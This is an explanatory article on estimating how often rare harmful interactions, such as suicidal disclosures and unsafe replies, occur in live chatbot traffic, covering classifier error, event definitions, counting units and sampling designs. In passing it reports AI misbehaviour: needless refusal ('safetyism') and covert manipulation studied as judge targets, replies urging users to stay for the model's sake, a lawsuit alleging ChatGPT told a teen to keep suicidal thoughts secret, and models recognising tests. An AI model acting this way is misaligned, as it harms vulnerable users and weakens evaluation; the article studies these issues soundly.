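# Estimating how often rare harmful interactions occur in live chatbot traffic

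## What a prevalence estimate is and why rarity makes it hard

A prevalence estimate for a chatbot is a figure for how often something occurs in its real use. Companies that run chatbots and the regulators who oversee them need to know in what share of live conversations something dangerous happens, such as a user disclosing a plan for suicide or the model helping someone build a weapon. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. No staff could read enough conversations to count such cases by hand, so software does most of the reading. The software makes mistakes, and when the event is rare, the mistakes can easily outnumber the real cases.

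### The terms

*Prevalence* is the share of units (messages, conversations or users) in a stated period that truly have a given property. For example, if users stated an intention to end their lives in 100 of last week's 1,000,000 conversations, the prevalence of such conversations was 1 in 10,000. These conversations are *production traffic*, meaning real exchanges between users and a deployed chatbot, as opposed to prompts written for a test.

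A *reference label* is the decision about a conversation that the estimators treat as the truth. It usually comes from trained people. For example, two psychologists might read a transcript and agree that the user meant what they wrote. A classifier judges most of the traffic instead. Often it is an *LLM judge*, a language model that receives a written definition and a transcript and returns yes or no. The *flag rate* is the share of units that the classifier marks yes. If it marks 1,095 conversations in a million, the flag rate is about 0.11%, regardless of how many conversations are actually harmful.

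*Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of true cases that the classifier flags. If it flags 95 of the 100 statements of intent, sensitivity is 95%. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, such as a user writing that their commute is killing them. If it flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, specificity is 99.9% and the false-positive rate is 0.1%. *Precision*, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged conversations that are true cases. If a reviewer opens 11 flagged conversations and finds six real disclosures, precision is 55%. Precision depends on how many true cases and non-cases there are, because it is calculated from both groups, whereas sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from only one.

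### A million conversations

In the 1,000,000 conversations with 100 true cases, a judge with 95% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would flag 95 of the true cases and miss five. It would also flag 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless conversations, or about 1,000. Only 95 of the 1,095 flags would be real, a precision of about 9%. A company that published the flag rate as the prevalence of suicidal intent would report about 11 times the true figure.

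OpenAI gave the same warning about its own figures, using the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a highly accurate test for that disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI said a system has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations.

False positives distort the flag count far more than missed cases do. If the judge's sensitivity fell from 95% to 50%, so that it missed half of the true cases, the number of flags would fall only from 1,095 to about 1,050. If its specificity fell from 99.9% to 99.8%, the flags would nearly double, to about 2,095. A real doubling of suicidal intent, from 100 conversations to 200, would raise the number of flags by less than 9%. At this prevalence, the raw flag rate mostly reflects the judge's false-positive rate, and rewording the judge's instructions can change it more than a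 change among the users would. OpenAI cautions that small differences in measurement can significantly affect numbers this low.

### How precision falls as the event gets rarer

The dependence on prevalence follows from Bayes' rule:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

The top line is the share of all conversations that the judge flags rightly, and the bottom line is the share that it flags at all. With the same judge at different prevalences, a million conversations give:

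| True prevalence | True flags | False flags | Precision | Flag rate as a multiple of prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 95,000 | 900 | 99% | 0.96 |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 990 | 91% | 1.05 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 49% | 1.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 1,000 | 9% | 11 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 101 |

From the top row to the bottom, the number of true flags falls, but the number of false flags hardly changes because almost every conversation is harmless in every row. In the top row, the flag rate is slightly too low because missed cases outnumber false flags. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives the prevalence above which the flag rate becomes too low instead of too high: the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive rate and the miss rate. For this judge, that is about 2%, far above the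 shares that OpenAI published. The same error rates can also be used to correct the raw flag rate.

Real judges are often much worse than the one in the example. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested language models as judges of covert manipulation in chatbot answers. They built about 400 prompt-and-answer pairs for each of ten kinds of manipulation, and about half the answers in each set were manipulative. For "safetyism", the needless refusal of legitimate questions, GPT-4.1 caught 99% of the cases with a precision of 82%, but it also flagged 24% of the clean answers. With those error rates, precision would be about 18% if 5% of answers were cases, and 0.4% if one in 1,000 were. The newer GPT-5.4 was not clearly better. When the judges had to spot any kind of manipulation without being given definitions, GPT-5.4 flagged fewer clean answers than GPT-4.1 (10%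 against 19%) but missed more of the manipulative ones (27% against 20%).

A perfect score on a set of this size is also weak evidence of high precision. On fabricated consensus ("most people think..."), GPT-4.1 flagged none of about 200 clean answers, so the formula gives a precision of 100% at any prevalence. But a judge that wrongly flags 1% of clean answers would still make no mistakes on 200 of them about 13% of the time, and its precision would be about 1% at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000.

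The low-prevalence figures are calculations, though, not measurements from live traffic. They assume that a judge's error rates stay the same when the mix of conversations changes, which may well be false. Ordinary traffic includes many conversations about things like recipes and spreadsheet formulas, which a judge is unlikely to mistake for a crisis, so specificity can be far higher there than on a laboratory set.

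Two measurements on live traffic support this. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge with blinded clinicians on 600 random conversations from a mental-health chatbot. The judge flagged 11, including all six that the clinicians confirmed, so its flag rate was nearly double the clinicians' 1.0%. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) used a GPT-5 model to label real replies by GPT-5.4, and it marked 3.7 in every 100,000 as unsafe help with self-harm. Even if every flag was false, the judge's false-positive rate on this traffic was at most about 3.7 in 100,000, which puts its specificity at 99.996% or better. The flag rate doesn't show how many flags were correct, so precision could be anywhere from zero to 100%. In a sample of roughly 700,000 conversations, that rate amounts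 to about 26 flagged replies, few enough for a person to read.

### Why a test suite cannot supply the number

Before releasing a model, developers already run it on a fixed set of prompts, called a test suite, and report the share of bad answers. That share can differ from the rate of bad answers users will encounter.

The prompts, however, are there because they are hard. One of OpenAI's suites, Challenging Prompts, consists of real user prompts that drew bad answers from earlier models. There is a good reason for this: a suite on which the model almost never fails can't show whether the next version is better. OpenAI says of the tests it reported in 2025 that their error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Williams and colleagues set the two kinds of rate side by side, and for GPT-5.4 some of them look like this (the last column is simple division):

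| Category | Unsafe answers on Challenging Prompts | Unsafe replies per 100,000 in production | Suite rate as a multiple of production rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,200 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | about 350 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

No single factor converts the suite's failure rates into production rates. Even the order of the categories differs. Violence failed more than twice as often as sexual content on the suite, but sexual content was eight times as common as violence in production. At least one category with no failures on the suite still occurred in production.

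The production column reports uncorrected flag rates and excludes business customers, Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments and users who opted out of having their data used for model improvement. But for judge error to account for the 350-fold gap, the judge would have had to miss more than 99% of the unsafe replies. Any false flags among the 3.7 would mean the true gap is even wider.

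The suite also doesn't reliably show whether the production rate is rising or falling. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, unsafe answers about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the suite but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 in production. Of 13 changes in which the production rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5, the suite result moved in the same direction in seven, about what would be expected by chance. Williams and colleagues also tried to predict production rates from suite results, by fitting each category's past suite scores to its past production rates. The prediction for self-harm was close, at 4.5 per 100,000 against an observed 3.7, but the prediction for non-violent wrongdoing was 0.7 against an observed 11.4.

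A test suite's failure rate is an average over the queries its builders chose, so it can differ from the rate in live traffic when they include a subject more or less often than users raise it. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), a survey of what health benchmarks contain, found that only 0.39% of their queries mentioned suicidal ideation and 0.19% self-harm. Of the 73 queries on suicidal ideation, 62 came from forum posts and just nine from benchmarks in the form of a conversation, which is how users in crisis reach a chatbot.

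Even if the mix were right, two problems would remain. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that harmful outputs can be rare among a "safe" model's answers to a prompt and still appear at the scale of deployment. A suite that runs each prompt only a few times will usually miss them. Test prompts also tend to look like tests, which can change how a model behaves. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

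Developers still need test suites for severe failures that are too rare to find by sampling traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that replays past conversations with a new model, and puts the method's lower limit at behaviours that occur about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of one million. Developers have to provoke such a failure to see it, and doing so shows them that the model can fail in this way but not how often it does.

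### The four steps of an estimate

Estimating prevalence from live traffic takes four steps: define the event, sample the traffic, label the sample, and correct the count for the labeller's errors. Each step can introduce a different kind of error into the estimate.

An estimate's definition may not match what the reader has in mind. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% and Williams and colleagues' figure of 3.7 per 100,000 both concern suicide and self-harm. They differ by a factor of 40 but don't conflict, because the first counts users who show signs of intent in a week and the second counts unsafe replies by the model.

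Sampling adds error because it leaves out some traffic and because chance affects which conversations are drawn. If the true prevalence is 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 conversations has a 37% chance of containing no cases.

Labelling adds misses and false flags, as in the million-conversation example. The reference labels can also be wrong, since the people who supply them disagree with one another.

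Correction subtracts the expected number of false flags, but the estimators must estimate the false-positive rate from a *calibration set*, a batch of conversations that have both a reference label and the judge's label. Suppose the set has 1,000 harmless conversations and the true false-positive rate is 0.1%. The judge is then about equally likely to flag none of them or one of them, and about half as likely to flag two. With one false flag in the set, the estimators subtract about 1,000 from the 1,095 flags, and the result is close to the true count. With none, they subtract nothing, and the result is about 11 times the true count. With two, they subtract about 2,000 and get a negative number.

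## Choosing the event and the unit to count

Defining the event, the first of the four steps, requires estimators to decide what qualifies as a case and whether to count messages, conversations or users. Either decision can change the published rate by a factor of ten or more for the same traffic.

### Four events that headlines merge

A headline about chatbots and suicide may refer to any of four events: a user shows signs of a crisis, the model answers badly, the user comes to harm, or the chatbot causes that harm. The lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine in April 2025 involves all four. According to Undark (2025), his parents blame ChatGPT for his death and allege that it urged him to keep his suicidal thoughts secret. The chat logs can show what he wrote and what the model replied, but not his death or whether he would have lived without the chatbot.

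Signs of suicidal intent appear in a transcript only if the user types them. Some people who type them are joking or testing the chatbot, and some people in real danger ask only for help with homework. A rate based on transcripts therefore measures the share of users who show signs of suicidal intent. The share who are actually suicidal could be higher or lower, and labelling the transcripts more carefully won't reveal it.

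Bad answers are easier to count because the whole answer is in the transcript, but someone still has to define "bad". In their audit of a mental-health chatbot, Stamatis and colleagues counted a failure whenever a user at risk received no crisis resources. One of these conversations counted as a failure even though the user left feedback saying that the urge to self-harm had gone away afterward.

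Most harm happens after the conversation ends, outside the chat log. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, argue that chat logs lack the information needed to detect psychological harm, which depends on the person and may build up over many conversations. Their detectors, built at Microsoft, instead flag eight behaviours in the model's replies, such as claiming to have emotions or asking the user to stay for the model's own sake. They warn that a detection is not evidence of harm to any particular user. For a similar reason, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, mainly rate conversations for their potential to harm, from none to severe, and treat visible harm, such as a user's later regret, as a lower bound on actual harm.

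Showing that a chatbot caused harm usually takes an experiment, because researchers need to know how similar people would have fared without it. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day trial that randomly assigned 981 people to a text or voice version of ChatGPT and to a daily task. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it could compare versions of the chatbot but couldn't compare using one with not using one. It was also far too small to study rare events. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, only one or two of the 981 people would show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week.

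### Severity levels

Crises vary in severity, so the definition also needs a minimum severity. Suppose labellers read a million conversations and find 50 in which the user has a suicide plan, another 300 with current thoughts of suicide but no plan, and another 2,000 with a passing wish not to wake up. If only plans count, the rate is 0.005%. If current thoughts count too, it is 0.035%, and if passing wishes also count, it is 0.235%. The rate rises about sevenfold each time because each milder group is much larger than the more severe groups combined.

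Small labelling errors at the boundary matter for the same reason. If labellers mistake 5% of the 2,000 passing wishes for current thoughts, they add 100 conversations to the 350 that belong above the boundary, and the middle rate rises by 29%.

*Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the definition of an event can change its estimated frequency. The study used one classifier to apply two definitions of a mental-health conversation to 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. The stricter definition required an identifiable real person who was explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem, and 0.21% of conversations met it. The looser one required only that the topic be present, even peripherally, and 4.90% met it, 23 times as many.

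Some of that gap may be classifier error. On a validation sample of 370 conversations, the classifier's specificity was 95%, which means a false-positive rate of 5%. That rate would be enough to produce the whole 4.90% without any true cases. McBain and colleagues' interval for the looser figure, 4.84% to 4.95%, covers only sampling error. They recommend reporting crisis conversations, clinically framed conversations and broader emotional conversations as separate tiers, which lets readers see how much of a total comes from the mildest tier.

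### Messages, conversations and users

The same cases can also give very different rates depending on the unit. Each unit needs its own denominator:

| Unit | Denominator | What the share is useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Message | All messages in the period, from users, the model or both | Estimating how often the model replies badly, or how many alerts a live filter would raise |
| Conversation | All conversations in the period above a stated minimum length | Estimating how often an exchange as a whole goes wrong |
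| User-week (one user in one week in which that user was active) | All users active in that week | Estimating how many people are affected |

The denominator needs as much care as the definition of a case. OpenAI published shares of "messages" without saying whether these include the model's replies. If they do, the rate of a sign that only users can show will be about half its rate among users' messages alone. Stamatis and colleagues left out sessions with fewer than three messages, which raises the rate if very short chats rarely contain a disclosure.

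The rate of bad answers can be calculated over all conversations or only over those where a particular situation, such as a crisis, arises. Suppose 100 of a million conversations involve a crisis and the model handles ten of them badly. The failure rate is 1 in 100,000 among all conversations but 10% among those involving a crisis. A company can use the lower rate to estimate how many failures to expect in its traffic, while the higher rate is the risk that a person in crisis faces.

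A share of users also depends on the time window. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* surveyed young people in the US and found that 19.2% had ever used a chatbot for mental-health advice. About a sixth of those users, or roughly 3% of all respondents, did so at least weekly.

Message counts give more weight to people who write more. According to the Raine complaint, ChatGPT used the word "suicide" 1,275 times in its conversations with Adam Raine. He could add hundreds of cases to a message count, but at most one per week to a count of user-weeks.

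This is why nobody can convert a share of messages into a share of users without knowing how the cases cluster. If a user counts as affected after one case message, the two are related as follows:

share of users = share of messages × (average messages per user / average case messages per affected user)

Suppose a million users each send 30 messages in a week, and 0.01% of the messages, or 3,000, are cases. If each case comes from a different user, 0.3% of users are affected. If 100 users send nothing but case messages, 0.01% of users are affected. The share of messages is the same, but the first situation involves 30 times as many people.

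The ratio of the percentage of users affected to the percentage of messages affected also varies in OpenAI's figures. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, a ratio of seven. For emotional reliance on the chatbot, the figures are 0.15% and 0.03%, a ratio of five. A ratio of seven would mean about four case messages per affected user if the average user had 30 messages a week, and ten if the average were 70. OpenAI did not report the average number of messages per user.

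### How false flags build up from messages to users

A classifier's mistakes also multiply when estimators move from messages to users. Suppose a message classifier has a false-positive rate of 1 in 20,000. No user is in crisis, and each user sends 30 messages a week. If the errors are independent, the chance that a user gets at least one false flag is:

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^30 ≈ 0.15%

Counting every user with at least one flag would give an estimate that 0.15% of weekly users are in crisis, when the true figure is zero. OpenAI published the same figure for suicidal planning or intent, though the match doesn't show that its figure consists of errors. The example shows how accurate a message classifier must be before anyone can use it to count users this way.

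The result also depends on how much people write. A user who sends 300 messages a week has a 1.5% chance of a false flag, ten times that of a user who sends 30. Heavy users would appear to be in crisis more often even if they were no different from anyone else. Phang and colleagues note a similar problem with marking a conversation as positive if any message in it triggers the classifier, as they did, because this can bias long conversations towards false positives. For their analysis of live traffic, they had the classifier judge each conversation as a whole instead.

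In practice, a classifier's errors are not independent, because their causes persist. A classifier may repeatedly flag a novelist whose suicidal character uses the language of a crisis in every chapter, or a nurse who asks about overdoses on every shift, though neither is in danger. *That Ain't You* (2014) found a similar pattern when it tested a system that checks whether an outgoing email fits its sender's habits. The system made almost no errors for people with consistent habits, but people with variable habits had more false alarms than average.

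Role-play can have the same effect in chatbot traffic. Akpinar and colleagues' judge flagged 26.7% of replies in conversations from the companion chatbot Replika for claiming a physical body. Of the flagged replies, 77% contained actions written between asterisks, compared with 25% of the others. Akpinar and colleagues haven't established how many of these flags are wrong. But if the judge mistakes these actions for literal claims, it will do so repeatedly with the users who enjoy role-play.

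The effect on a user count depends on how concentrated the errors are. In each row below, a million users send 30 messages each and the classifier makes the same 1,500 mistakes:

| Who draws the false flags | False-positive rate on their messages | Users with at least one flag | Users with two or more flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1 in 20,000 | 1,499 | 1 |
| 1% of users | 1 in 200 | 1,396 | 99 |
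| 0.1% of users | 1 in 20 | 785 | 446 |
| 0.01% of users | 1 in 2 | 100 | 100 |

Mild clustering barely lowers the number of flagged users, while extreme clustering cuts it by a factor of 15, so 0.15% is close to the worst case for this average error rate. But clustering makes the errors harder to remove. Requiring two flagged messages per user eliminates nearly all errors if they are independent, but none if they fall on 100 novelists and nurses.

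Clustered errors are also easy to miss when estimators check the classifier. If they check it on messages from 1,000 random users, there is a 90% chance that the sample will include none of those 100 people, in which case the classifier would appear to make no mistakes.

Repeated flags on one person may be false or genuine, because both false flags and true cases cluster. Phang and colleagues studied about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode with classifiers for emotional cues such as seeking support. Most users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a few triggered them in more than half of their conversations. A novelist with ten false flags and a person with ten real disclosures have the same count, so someone has to read the messages to tell them apart.

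### Borderline cases

The definition also has to settle cases that careful readers would label differently. The right label often depends on which of the four events the estimators are counting.

A story about a character's suicide is usually not a sign that its author is in crisis, so a count of users in crisis should normally leave it out. The stricter definition that McBain and colleagues used excludes such stories by requiring a real person. However, some people describe their own plans through a character, so labellers need a rule for stories that match what users have said about themselves. A count of bad answers can't exclude all fiction, because usable instructions for suicide are just as dangerous in a story.

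A student who asks how many people die by suicide each year isn't showing signs of intent. But in one published test that Stamatis and colleagues reran, the simulated user first asks directly how to kill themselves, then claims to need the information for an academic argument. A labeller who sees only one of the later messages would take this user for a student. Labellers therefore need to see the earlier messages even when they are counting individual messages rather than conversations.

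A user who fears that a friend will attempt suicide has shown no intent to harm themselves. Similarly, Stamatis and colleagues told their judge to flag a conversation about worries over a child's safety only if the user expresses an intent to harm themselves. The model's advice could still affect whether the friend gets help, so a count of bad answers should cover these conversations.

The instructions tell the judge to exclude suicidal thoughts that the user clearly places in the past, such as "I used to wish I were dead but I don't anymore", but to be cautious if the thoughts occurred in the last few days or weeks. This leaves room for disagreement about whether to count an attempt made ten days ago, and a fixed time limit would settle the question.

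One user in the audit had explained a private code to the chatbot, in which shapes and symbols stood for things like self-harm and colours showed how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, the chatbot's separate safety classifier missed it, but the chatbot itself interpreted it correctly and offered crisis resources. A labeller who never saw the explanation would be very unlikely to recognise the risk.

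*Signs spread over several conversations.* Suppose a user asks on Monday how to rehome a dog, on Wednesday how to write a will, and on Friday how to word a goodbye letter. Each conversation alone might not count as a case, but the three together might. Stamatis and colleagues let their judge read earlier sessions as background but told it to base its decision on the current one. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to analysing single transcripts. To count such users, labellers would have to read the whole week together, which costs more and exposes more of the user's private life.

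Even a careful definition will leave some cases between categories. In *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026), annotators had a separate "Borderline" label for posts that contribute to a misleading narrative without necessarily containing an outright falsehood. Estimators of chatbot harm who use such a label can publish the rate both with and without the borderline cases.

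## Drawing the sample

The simplest way to choose which units to label is to draw a simple random sample, in which every unit from the period has the same chance of selection. The estimated rate is the number of cases in the sample divided by the number of units in it. Labelling errors add a source of error beyond sampling, but the calculations here assume that every label is right.

### What a simple random sample costs

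If the prevalence is p, a sample of n units will contain about np cases. The standard error measures how far estimates from repeated samples would typically fall from the truth. Dividing it by p gives the relative standard error:

relative standard error = √((1 − p) / (np)) ≈ 1 / √(expected number of cases)

When harmful conversations are rare, the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many of them the sample contains. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100, which means labelling about 1,000,000 conversations if the prevalence is 0.01% and about 67,000 if it is 0.15%. At five minutes per conversation, one expert would need about 83,000 hours to read a million, or more than 40 years of full-time work.

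The total amount of traffic hardly affects how precisely a random sample of a given size can estimate a rate. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that 700 million users were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. A million random messages from that traffic are about as informative as a million from a service a hundredth of the size.

Sample sizes typical of opinion polls are far too small for rare events. A poll of 600 people has a margin of error of at most four percentage points, which is 400 times a prevalence of 0.01%. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, calculated that the textbook 95% interval from a sample of 600 would contain a true prevalence of 0.01% only 5.8% of the time. About 94% of such samples contain no cases, and the textbook formula then gives an interval from zero to zero.

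McGrath and Burke recommend setting the margin of error at between 10% and 50% of the prevalence. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a 50% margin takes about 150,000 conversations and a 10% margin about 3.8 million. These margins are 1.96 standard errors, so the million-conversation sample has a margin of about 20%. Estimators have to guess the prevalence before they can choose a sample size. If they guess 1 in 10,000 and the truth is 1 in 100,000, a million conversations will contain about ten cases, and the relative standard error will be 32%.

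### Few cases, or none

Suppose the estimators label n random conversations and find no cases. If the true prevalence is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the prevalence at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result is called the *rule of three*. If 600 conversations contain no cases, prevalence could still be as high as 0.5%. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, labellers would have to read 30,000 conversations without finding a case.

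The rule is well known in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons when some were claiming that their operations had no deaths or complications. The rule gives only an upper bound, so the true rate may be far lower. The bound also depends on how well people looked for events, a point that *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes about drug trials that report no side effects. If labellers recognise only half of the harmful interactions they read, the bound doubles to 6/n.

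When the sample contains a few cases, estimators need an interval that works for small counts. The Clopper–Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, comes directly from the binomial distribution. For x cases in n units, the lower end is the prevalence at which a sample would have a 2.5% chance of containing x or more cases. The upper end is the prevalence at which it would have a 2.5% chance of containing x or fewer. In a spreadsheet, the two ends are:

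lower = BETA.INV(0.025, x, n − x + 1)

upper = BETA.INV(0.975, x + 1, n − x)

With no cases, the lower end is zero. The Wilson interval is an approximation that needs no special function. With p̂ = x/n and z = 1.96, it is:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

In a sample of 100,000 conversations, these formulas and the textbook one (p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), the Wald interval) give the following 95% intervals, in cases per 100,000:

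| Cases in the sample | Wald | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 3.8 |
| 1 | −1.0 to 3.0 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 0.2 to 5.7 |
| 3 | −0.4 to 6.4 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 1.0 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 3.8 to 16 | 4.8 to 18 | 5.4 to 18 |
| 100 | 80 to 120 | 81 to 122 | 82 to 122 |

In the first row, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is 3.7 rather than 3 because the interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, whereas the rule of three allows the full 5% at the upper end.

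The Wald interval is misleading when there are fewer than about ten cases, so estimators should use Wilson or Clopper–Pearson instead. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true rate at least as often as its stated confidence level, but it tends to be wider than necessary. McGrath and Burke found that it requires about 40% more units than Wilson to reach a margin of 40%. Both intervals are still wide when the count is very small. In the audit by Stamatis and colleagues, clinicians confirmed six cases among 600 random conversations, which gives a Clopper–Pearson interval of about 0.4% to 2.2%.

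### Several units from one user

All of these formulas assume that the units are independent, but messages from the same user usually aren't. Someone who writes about suicide once is much more likely than a stranger to do so again, so a second message from that person adds less information than a message from somebody new. The *design effect* is the factor by which this clustering inflates the variance of the estimate:

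design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of sampled messages per user, and ρ is the correlation between the labels of two messages from the same user. For a rare event, ρ is roughly the chance that a second random message from a user is a case if the first one was.

Suppose estimators draw 20 messages from each of 5,000 users, and the correlation between messages from the same user, ρ, is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 100,000 messages give about as much precision as 15,000 independent ones. At a prevalence of 0.15%, the sample would contain about 150 cases. The simple formula, which assumes independent messages, would give a relative standard error of about 8%, but the actual figure would be about 21%.

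Collecting more messages from the same people soon stops helping. However large m becomes, the effective sample size can't exceed the number of users divided by ρ. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected more than 125,000 conversations from 300 paid volunteers, an average of over 400 each. If ρ were 0.3 for some rare event, those conversations would be equivalent to at most 1,000 independent ones. The volunteers also weren't typical users, since each needed at least 100 conversations to take part.

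The simplest fix is to draw one message per user, but then each user counts equally, however much they write, and the result is no longer the share of all messages. Drawing one message per conversation has a similar effect. Suppose 90% of conversations have two messages, the other 10% have 40, and cases make up 1 in 1,000 messages in the long conversations and none in the short ones. Cases are then 0.07% of all messages, but a sample of one message per conversation would put them at 0.01%. Weighting each sampled message by the number of messages in its conversation can correct this.

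OpenAI has used both designs. Chatterji and colleagues drew about 1.1 million conversations and took one message from each. According to *Download data and methodology*, OpenAI sampled uniformly over messages for its later usage statistics, and this change shifts some of the reported shares.

To estimate the share of weekly users with at least one case, estimators should draw users with equal probability and label everything those users wrote that week. If they draw messages and look up the senders, the sample will contain too many heavy users. If labellers read only some of each user's messages, they will miss cases. Users sent an average of about 26 messages a week in July 2025. If one of a user's 26 messages is a case, labellers who read six at random have a 23% chance of seeing it.

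Adjusting for clustering requires knowing which messages came from the same person, and public logs often lack that information. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) treats each scrambled internet address in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, as one user. To remove addresses that many people probably shared, the study dropped 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total. Such a filter could also remove some of the heaviest individual users.

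### Sampling by classifier score

Estimators can get by with fewer labels if they read more of the conversations that are likely to be cases. They first score every conversation with a *screener*, a classifier that needs little compute, and group the conversations into strata by score. Labellers then read a random sample from each stratum. Each labelled conversation is given an *inverse-probability weight*, which is one divided by its chance of selection. If labellers read one in ten conversations in a stratum, each one they read counts for ten.

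Suppose that 10,000 of 1,000,000 conversations score high and 990,000 score low. Labellers read 3,000 in all:

| Stratum | Conversations | Audited | Cases found | Weight | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 10,000 | 1,000 | 80 | 10 | 800 |
| Low score | 990,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 495 | 0 |

The point estimate is 800 cases, a prevalence of 0.08%. Without the weights, 80 cases in 3,000 conversations would give 2.7%, about 33 times as high.

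The scores don't need to be accurate probabilities for this to work. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, point out that the estimate is valid as long as the labellers sample randomly within each stratum and weight the results by stratum size. A poor screener makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. But every stratum needs some labels, because if labellers read only high-scoring conversations, weighting cannot account for the cases the screener missed.

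In the example, those missed cases are the main source of uncertainty. The high stratum is fairly well measured, with a 95% interval of about 650 to 985 cases. For the low stratum, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/2,000, or 0.15%. That is about 1,485 cases among the 990,000 conversations, nearly twice the point estimate. A single case found there would have added 495 to the estimate and raised the prevalence from 0.08% to 0.13%.

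The usual variance formula does not reflect this. When the sample from the low stratum contains no cases, the stratum's estimated variance is zero, so the formula gives an interval of about 0.06% to 0.10%, as though the stratum were known to be empty. A report should give the bound for the low stratum separately. Lowering that bound to 80 cases, a tenth of the estimate, would require labellers to read about 37,000 low-scoring conversations without finding a case.

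An audit of the low stratum will also often find no cases when a few exist. If the stratum held 99 cases, or 1 in 10,000, an audit of 2,000 would find none of them 82% of the time, so the estimated total would usually be about 800 when the truth was 899. In the remaining audits, the estimate would be at least 495 higher. It would be right on average, but the estimate for the low stratum would almost never be close to the true count.

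*Neyman allocation* is the division of labels that minimises the variance for a fixed total. It gives each stratum labels in proportion to:

stratum size × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the prevalence within the stratum. A stratum gets more labels if it is large or if its labels vary more. With 99 cases in the low stratum, various ways of using 3,000 labels compare as follows:

| Design | High-score labels | Low-score labels | Standard error, in cases |
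|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 30 | about 2,970 | 547 |
| Proportional to stratum size | 30 | 2,970 | 528 |
| Equal | 1,500 | 1,500 | 265 |
| As in the example | 1,000 | 2,000 | 237 |
| Neyman | 645 | 2,355 | 230 |

A simple random sample would need about 16,000 labels to match the precision of the example's 3,000.

This ranking partly reverses the one Choi and colleagues found when they simulated audits of a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. With 200 labels, equal allocation had a typical error of 4.6 percentage points, while proportional and Neyman allocation each had about 2.5. But the model was right about 80% of the time, so neither right nor wrong answers were rare. When nearly all the harmful cases lie in 1% of the traffic, proportional allocation puts 99% of the labels elsewhere.

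Estimators can't calculate the Neyman allocation exactly, because it depends on the number of cases in the low stratum, which they are trying to estimate. The best split would be about 1,400 high-scoring and 1,600 low-scoring conversations if that stratum held ten cases, but about 240 and 2,760 if it held 990. If they assume the low stratum has no cases because the audit found none, the formula assigns it no labels. A sensible plan is to set a minimum for that stratum, based on the bound they are willing to report, and then divide up the remaining labels.

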